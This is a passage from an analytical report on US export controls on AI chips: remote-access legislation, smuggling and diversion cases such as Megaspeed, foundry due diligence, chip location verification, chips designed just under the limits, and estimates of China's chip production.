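Congress has considered a more direct solution, giving BIS power over remote access itself. The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Senators from both parties introduced a companion to a new version in December 2025, and the House passed that version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In March 2026 the legislation was before the Senate Banking Committee, and there was no sign of a Senate vote by early December.

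The bill would let the President control remote access under the 2018 Act, in addition to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different place from the user. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to specify in regulations which items and customers need a licence.

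This would cover the operator in Virginia, because everything in the United States is under US jurisdiction. BIS would also no longer have to show that anyone had transferred a chip or changed its use. It could require a licence for a service that had run unchanged for years, whether in Frankfurt or Virginia.

The definition is very broad, covering even "negligent" access, whereas section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows. It could also apply to Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are subject to US export law because SMIC makes them with American machines, so a company in Beijing that logs in to an Ascend cluster in Shanghai would be a foreign person gaining remote access to an item under US jurisdiction. The bill would let BIS impose a licence requirement there, though BIS could hardly enforce it. The Senate version gives examples of the uses its sponsors had in mind, such as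 training models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The bill also makes the November rule harder to defend. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said that when foreign companies train models on American chips remotely, BIS "has no authority to require a license". A company challenging section 744.24 could quote this to argue that BIS had taken a power that Congress was still debating. BIS would reply that it licenses transfers of chips, over which it has always had authority. The company would also struggle to get its case heard, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export rules from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. It would have to show that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether.

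If the bill passes, cloud companies will have to find out much more about their customers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) advises them to expect closer checks on foreign users, particularly any with ties to China, and to keep records of individual transactions. A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026), two House members introduced it in June 2026, and one said it would give American companies the legal clarity to report customers.

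The US government has already shown that it can restrict remote services from American companies without either bill. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them (Masnick 2026, *export controls*). A cloud company in Virginia would probably comply just as quickly with a similar order about its Chinese customers, but an operator in Frankfurt or Johor would first ask a local lawyer whether it had to comply.

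## How are the rules evaded, and how well are they enforced abroad?

Export controls rely on somebody being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and notice if it is moved elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability. Checking is also harder abroad. An American investigator who suspects a warehouse in California can ask a judge for a search warrant, but if the servers are in Johor, the investigator needs Malaysia's consent to inspect them, and the papers showing who paid may be in Singapore, Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

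Enforcement often depends on proving what a seller knew. Until November 2026 a company could ship accelerators to most buyers in Malaysia without a licence, and it usually broke US law only if it knew the chips were going on to China. That knowledge is harder to prove when chips pass through a chain of four resellers, because each can produce an order naming the next one as its customer. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries removes part of this problem, because an unlicensed sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer is now a violation whatever the seller believed about where the chips would end up.

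Sellers also have to find out who owns their customers. A licence requirement that depends on the location of a buyer's ultimate parent works only if the seller can identify the parent, and a company register may show no more than a holding company and a director who acts for someone else. (BIS's rule on companies at least half owned by listed organisations would give sellers more to trace, but BIS suspended it in November 2025.)

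In an *end-use check*, an American official visits a buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as declared. The visit requires the host government's permission. Since October 2022, BIS has put pressure on reluctant governments through their companies. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which stops suppliers from using licence exceptions to ship to it. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List.

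Even a host country that is willing to help can investigate only so much on its own. Speaking about three men charged with fraud in February 2025, Singapore's minister for home affairs said the country had "no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Singapore had asked the United States for information because the suppliers had American links, and Malaysia because the servers had gone there. By November 2026, the ministry was complaining that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

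BIS is a small agency for work on this scale. Its budget was about $191 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, roughly the price of 8,000 accelerators. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them, in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. It completed around 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, but those covered every kind of controlled product in some 60 countries.

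### Resellers, false users and offshore subsidiaries

The simplest way to evade the controls is to resell chips through a country that doesn't face them. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for verifying where chips are, notes that the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. If the charges are right, the scheme began in the same month as the controls.

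Other schemes deceive the seller about who will use the hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a March 2026 indictment over servers assembled in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used a pass-through company and forged documents to hide their real Chinese customers. The defendants also allegedly set out dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so an inspection that only counts machines may prove little.

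Chinese companies can also buy through subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023 these subsidiaries have needed a licence wherever they are, so evading the rule means concealing the parent company. When BIS tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025, it cited "persistent efforts" to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

### How many chips have reached China?

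*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China illegally through 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit accounts for differences between chips by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

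Epoch started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. It puts this at about a quarter of the compute China got from legal imports and its own production, which implies a lawful supply of around 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips to that figure shows how much of China's total depends on them:

| Epoch's estimate of smuggling | China's total supply | Smuggled share |
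|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | about 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | about 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | about 2.8 million | 57% |

Even at the low end of estimates, smuggling accounts for a large part of China's AI compute, though in that case China would have managed without it.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, covered 2024 alone. Drawing on press reports and online sales listings, it put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among sellers who stated their stock, those listing servers claimed an average of about 1,200 chips and those listing separate cards claimed 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because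 sellers can invent stock figures and several middlemen can advertise the same servers.

Two other estimates are in dollars. The *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company documents and interviews that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or fewer if buyers paid black-market prices. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page added a comparison of customs records by Isabel Juniewicz. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

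A gap of $3.2 billion is enough to buy about 107,000 chips at the same price. Such gaps can have innocent causes, since countries often record goods differently when they pass through a third port. Not every server holds AI chips, either. Still, China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's recorded exports, and this method does not depend on anyone having caught a smuggler.

The CNAS and Epoch medians are consistent only if the trade grew a lot in 2025 or CNAS's figure was too low. Growth is plausible, partly because the units differ. One B200 equals more than two H100s by the US measure of computing power.

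Detected cases provide a minimum for these estimates, but an uncertain one, because many are still allegations and some of the chips in Epoch's count are missing, not traced to China. The cases are also unrepresentative, since an American indictment usually needs a defendant, a payment or an email that American investigators can reach, and schemes run entirely by people in Asia are therefore less likely to appear. More indictments could mean more smuggling or just more investigators. The cases alone can't show whether Epoch's median or the top of its range is closer to the truth. About 45 per cent of the smuggled computing power has left a public trace if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the top of the range is.

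### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

Perhaps the largest known leak involved chips made by TSMC rather than smuggled servers. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier, reported the discovery to the American and Taiwanese governments.

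According to press reports, TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips for AI. In January 2025 BIS added sixteen companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, fourteen in China and two in Singapore.

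Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials had told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies. If each die provides about a third of an H100's computing power, two million would equal about 670,000 H100s, roughly Epoch's median estimate of all computing power smuggled through 2025. Huawei could not use all of the dies, because some fail in packaging and each finished processor needs scarce high-bandwidth memory.

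Unlike a shell company, TSMC had lawyers, a compliance department and a lot to lose by angering the US government, yet it still made the dies for years. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but none appears to have followed.

### What a foundry now has to check

In its January 2025 rule on advanced chips, the *Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, BIS explained why a careful foundry could be deceived. Foundries had relied largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance, and a contract may even forbid a foundry to analyse the design file. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but then found that smaller chips could also exceed the control threshold. A customer could order modest dies from the foundry and have a separate packaging company combine them into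 a powerful processor.

The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the foundry. Its presumption of control covers any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or better, and BIS provided three ways of rebutting it:

- An approved designer vouches for the chip. BIS's original list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony.
- The foundry, if it packages the chip itself, or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to as much as 40 billion in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory.
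- An "authorised" designer vouches for the chip. Such a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a close partner country, have no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and let the foundry report on it to BIS every quarter.

The transistor count matters because a foundry and a packaging company can together check it without relying on the designer's claims. For authorised designers, the foundry also fills in a vetting form to check for signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a buyer who pays too much.

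BIS meant the third route to be temporary. Authorised designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas note that, as a side effect, the presumption also covers chips with no AI use, which may lose their export permission simply because no trusted party can vouch for them. A Chinese designer could not become approved or authorised, but it could still use an approved packaging company outside China to confirm the transistor count.

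The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to rebut by applying stricter checks to designers in the countries that now face a chip licence requirement, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Those countries would include Singapore, so moving a front company there from Shenzhen no longer helps as much.

This rule is probably the most enforceable of BIS's measures against diversion, because very few factories outside China can make these chips, all of them need American tools, and BIS no longer has to prove that a foundry suspected its customer. The rule does not address the resale or transfer of genuine Nvidia chips after they leave TSMC.

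### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds and rents out data centres, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years. Bloomberg found that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025 (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The company began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Since November 2023 its sole owner has been Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only listed director of both.

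Renting those chips to Chinese companies was lawful until November 2026. A business with Chinese origins and customers could therefore have legally operated billions of dollars of accelerators, as long as it kept the chips in Malaysia and its other permitted locations and no undisclosed Chinese parent was behind the purchases. Whether a crime occurred depends largely on whether servers went on to China.

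American and Singaporean officials were looking into Megaspeed well before the case became widely known. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the American chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

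Singapore's police and customs had been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when buying servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found not enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence. But they concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they issued her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The register listed Huang as a director only until November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, so the listed directors were a poor guide to who ran the company.

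Megaspeed said it took export controls seriously and had hired an American law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's trade ministry began checking with customs whether chips imported by SpeedMatrix, a local Megaspeed unit, had left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. They include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that is owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financing arrangement with Speedmatrix. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and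 made no finding that diversion had occurred.

On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced new charges against three individuals in the March case over dummy servers. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The allegations have not been proven.

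BIS needed much less evidence for the listing than prosecutors will need for a conviction. The listing led DayOne, a large data centre company, to cut its ties with Speedmatrix within days (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). But Megaspeed had already bought its chips by then, and BIS had known enough to inspect the company seventeen months earlier. A listing can cut an operator off from landlords, spare parts and future chips, but it can't recover servers already in China.

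### Prosecutions and penalties

The Justice and Commerce departments counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations between January 2025 and November 2026. The table lists some of the main cases and two corporate settlements over chip design software and chipmaking equipment.

| Case | Conduct | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Sold chip design software to a Chinese military university | Over $140 million in penalties | Guilty plea and settlement |
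| Los Angeles case, August 2025 | Allegedly shipped Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars of goods | Two people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas, December 2025 | Exported or tried to export H100s and H200s | At least $160 million of goods | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment to SMIC through South Korea | About $252 million in penalties | Settled with BIS |
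| New York case, March 2026 | Allegedly sold servers to China through a pass-through company | Billions of dollars of goods | Two arrested, one a fugitive; new charges in December |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | Allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork | Over $300 million of goods | Owner arrested |

The departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties compared with the Biden administration, but they don't give the underlying figures. The claim is hard to reconcile with the $300 million fine on Seagate in 2023, because eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion.

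Singapore prosecutes some similar conduct under its own law, charging people with lying to suppliers rather than with breaching American export rules. Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists new charges from July, including fraud and money laundering, against people connected with three companies in the Aperia Group and a fourth company. Using its own law lets Singapore act against smugglers without accepting that American law applies on its territory, but fraud charges might not cover a reseller whose supplier knew the truth and so was not deceived.

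Fines work well against companies like Applied Materials. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If the company makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, the maximum fine outweighs the profit when the chance of detection is above one in ten. If BIS settles for twice the profit, as it roughly did with Seagate, the chance has to be above one in two. Fines do little to deter a trading company that can close next week and reopen under another name.

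### Reporting duties and chips that prove where they are

BIS also tries to learn about diversion earlier by making companies report. The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on sales to the exempt American-headquartered buyers in the five added countries. Officials can then compare what different companies claim about the same customer. Lin and Harithas doubt that BIS has the staff and systems to do this well. Sellers also often can't see whether their customer has passed the chips on.

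Several researchers and members of Congress would prefer to use the chip itself to verify its location. In the usual design, each chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, because the nearest point there is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a response would need about 20 milliseconds.

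A chip's owner can delay its reply to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner, so the check is hard to cheat without extracting the chip's key. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network congestion may have caused the delay. *5G CATS* proposes building cryptographic authorisation on 5G mobile networks instead. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own location software, but customers can choose whether to install it.

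The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate in May 2025, would require location verification for exports of advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill does not appear to have become law by November 2026, when *5G CATS* still described the controls as governing sales without verifying where chips end up.

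Compulsory location verification would have helped with Megaspeed, because officials could have checked the chips' locations electronically instead of relying on a visit and an inventory. It would be less useful for chips already sold, whose owners might have to install new software voluntarily. It also can't identify the user, because an accelerator in Johor shows the same location whether a Malaysian bank or a company in Beijing is renting it.

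## Can companies and countries design their way out of the rules?

A company can get round export rules without breaking the law. It can build a chip that stays just under the legal limits, or replace the American parts in its product. A government can go further and pay for a supply chain that doesn't depend on American technology.

### Chips built just under the limit

The October 2022 chip control covered only chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect is the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

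Nvidia's A100 reached the rule's thresholds for both computing power and interconnect speed. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the faster H100 and sold it as the H800. Chips training a large model constantly exchange data, so the slower link reduced performance somewhat, but engineers could partly work around it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

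In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect limit and added one for performance density (TPP per square millimetre). Dropping the interconnect limit was enough to catch the A800 and H800, because both chips already exceeded the old performance limit, though officials said the density limit would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily. The density limit is aimed at a different workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains.

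Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had the same area as the H100 but far less arithmetic speed. Its TPP was 2,368 (296 × 8), below the 2,400 at which the lower control category starts. Its density was 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), and a chip with its TPP would have needed a licence at a density of 3.2 or more.

| Chip | Limits in force | What Nvidia cut | What it kept | How the rule then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
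| A800 (2022) | TPP and interconnect speed together | Interconnect, from 600 to 400 GB/s | TPP of 4,992 | BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | The same | Interconnect, from 900 to 400 GB/s | TPP of about 15,800 | The same |
| H20 (2024) | TPP and performance density | TPP, from about 15,800 to 2,368 | Interconnect of 900 GB/s and faster memory than the H100's | Licence required from April 2025 |

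In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned an AI chip around a limit, she would control it the very next day. The H20 stayed on sale for about a year. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The control also covered AMD's MI308, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. (Washington later reopened H20 sales while bargaining with Beijing.)

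Nvidia could keep doing this because a chip has several kinds of performance, and each rule measured only one or two of them. The H20, which was permitted, has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H100, which was banned, so it is poor for training. But it can be faster at generating text with a trained model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, or fragment of a word. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or 57 tokens per second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48.

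The A800 and H800 kept their full arithmetic speed, so the 2022 rule did little to limit them. It would be unfair to call the H20 a loophole, because it gave up most of that speed, which is roughly what BIS had asked for. But it could still run models well, and running models had become about as important as training them. BIS could measure more aspects of a chip's performance, but it would then catch more ordinary chips. It could also judge each chip individually, but a designer would then have to work on a product for years without knowing whether it could be sold.

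### The "ITAR-free" satellites

In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from its arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the milder rules that BIS administers. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, then allegedly helped China find out why rockets carrying their satellites had failed, and officials worried that this also helped China's missile programme. Congress responded by putting satellites back under ITAR from 1999.

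The ITAR have no minimum threshold, so an entire foreign product comes under them if it contains any ITAR-controlled item, as the law firm Milbank explains. A French satellite with one such American component therefore needed the State Department's permission to go to China. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised a satellite without any of these components as "ITAR-free", and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line.

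American manufacturers lost a lot of market share in these years, though the figures depend on what one counts. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, from 2006, put their share of commercial communications satellites at 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent afterwards. Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export rules, and some friendly customers also turned to other suppliers. Arabsat awarded the contract for two satellites to the European company Astrium instead of Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery. The article estimated the total loss at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, but attributed part of it to a slump in telecoms and other governments' purchasing policies.

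Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the rule's effect was much smaller. A US government study had found that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. By 2013, with satellites still under the ITAR, the share was 69 per cent. Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order.

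Because of that delay, many satellites launched between 2002 and 2005 would have been ordered soon after Congress tightened the rules, so the timing of the fall is consistent with the rules having caused it. But the first ITAR-free satellite went up in April 2005, so its revenue can't explain a fall that had mostly happened by then. Customers' fear of American paperwork is a more likely cause than the French product. The recovery under the same rules suggests that even this effect was temporary, or that the telecoms slump caused much of the fall.

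The ITAR-free satellite also contained ITAR parts. In August 2013 Thales Alenia Space announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying hardware as civilian since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. The State Department blamed the suppliers, including the New York company Aeroflex, and not Thales, which had already given up the product line. A manufacturer that wants to avoid ITAR parts has to rely on its suppliers to classify them correctly.

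The United States relaxed the rules anyway. Most commercial communications satellites left the ITAR on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Satellite Export Control Reform Takes Effect* (2014). The reform helped American companies with customers in friendly countries, but not with those in China. When a commenter asked for the usual 25 per cent threshold on foreign satellites going to China, BIS refused, writing in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) that Congress required a zero threshold and that BIS would have kept one even if it had a choice.

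### Have chip toolmakers removed American parts?

Many commenters on the 2022 chip rule warned that it might likewise lead to "a designing out of U.S.-origin content", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023). BIS responded by requiring exporters to print the control numbers of advanced chips and computers on their invoices, so that foreign manufacturers would at least know which of their parts were controlled.

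There is little public evidence that established toolmakers have since removed American parts to escape US law. Japanese and Dutch companies have less reason to do so because BIS exempts exporters in both countries from its newest rules on chipmaking tools, and their own governments control exports of the most advanced machines.

Toolmakers build a lot of their equipment abroad. Liang and Wang (2026), citing an industry study in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report that American chipmakers buy 95 per cent of their equipment and materials from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan, but only 68 per cent of what they buy is made there. Lower costs and nearby customers explain much of this, and some of it predates the controls, such as Lam Research's large Malaysian plant, which opened in 2021. Moving a factory can reduce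 a machine's American content, but a machine that Lam builds in Malaysia with American technology can still fall under the direct product rule.

The clearest sign of a shift is that Samsung and SK Hynix, the Korean memory makers, have been testing etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC at their plants in China for about two years. Three people familiar with the tests told reporters that the companies wanted protection against tighter American controls, according to trend.at's *Insider* (2026). Price may be another reason, since Chinese machines cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Western ones, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). The tests don't show that either company is ready to rely on the machines.

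### Why the direct product rule is harder to escape

A manufacturer can usually avoid the *de minimis* rule by reducing the share of American content in its product below the threshold. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips has no such threshold, so a chip plant does not escape it by replacing all but one of its essential American machines.

Old machines count as well. If a plant bought American etching machines in 2019 and has bought only Chinese equipment since, its chips stay under US jurisdiction until it retires the last essential American machine, which could take decades given how long chipmaking equipment can run.

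A toolmaker can't avoid the rules by replacing an American control chip with a Taiwanese one, or even one from China's SMIC, because the plants that make both use American machines. It would need proof from every supplier that no American-derived equipment had been used on the chip.

For a factory in Shanghai, though, getting new machines, spare parts and memory is a bigger problem than escaping US jurisdiction, because foreign suppliers can withhold them. Huawei's Ascend chips are under US law, and Huawei sells them in China anyway. Escaping jurisdiction matters more for exports, because a Malaysian data centre could use a chip with no American connection without worrying about BIS.

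### How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

Other estimates differ. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei puts two compute dies in each of its main chips, so that would be enough for only about 800,000 chips. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If each matched Huawei's newest chip, Cambricon would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's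 output.

The gap per chip is also wide. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But the version of the 950 with faster memory would match the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar at Epoch's assumed prices of $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for the B300.

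Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 in late 2026. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in the larger system a full-speed connection, so performance will depend heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

SMIC, which makes most of these chips, gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does. The working share, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model is:

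yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of only 12 per cent. The dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, measured about 665 square millimetres, and those in the 950 measure about 400. The same calculation gives yields of 18 and 35 per cent respectively, so a wafer of the smaller dies produces about twice as much usable silicon. Real yields are probably higher, because a maker can switch off the faulty section of a die and sell the rest.

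JP Morgan estimates that SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips (Tom's Hardware). But SMIC now has enough capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced plants would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies a month from 20,000 of them.

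### The memory shortage

Huawei's tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch's production estimate shows how Huawei works around it:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

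About a third of these chips rely on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during the year. Huawei also used stockpiled TSMC dies for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis put that stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder. The recent growth in Ascend output is therefore a poor guide to what a purely Chinese supply chain can produce. Epoch calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

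Even the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Without those chips, Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's output. The estimate of smuggled memory is even less certain. Epoch infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

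In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but conceded that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Which machines and software China still needs

Chinese factories don't publish lists of their equipment, so figures for the Chinese-made share of each kind of machine are rough. But it is fairly clear that Chinese toolmakers do best with machines that clean wafers and worst with machines that print patterns on them.

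| Step | Chinese supply | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and stripping | About half of China's needs in late 2025, by analysts' estimates | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Etching | Good enough for Korean companies to test | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Depositing films | Growing, but weaker at the most advanced steps | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Bonding stacked chips | Early; the toolmaker Naura unveiled a machine in March 2026 | EV Group, Besi |
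| Inspection and measurement | Small | KLA |
| Advanced lithography | None in volume production | ASML |

Lithography holds China back most. Epoch doesn't expect China to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ASML machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

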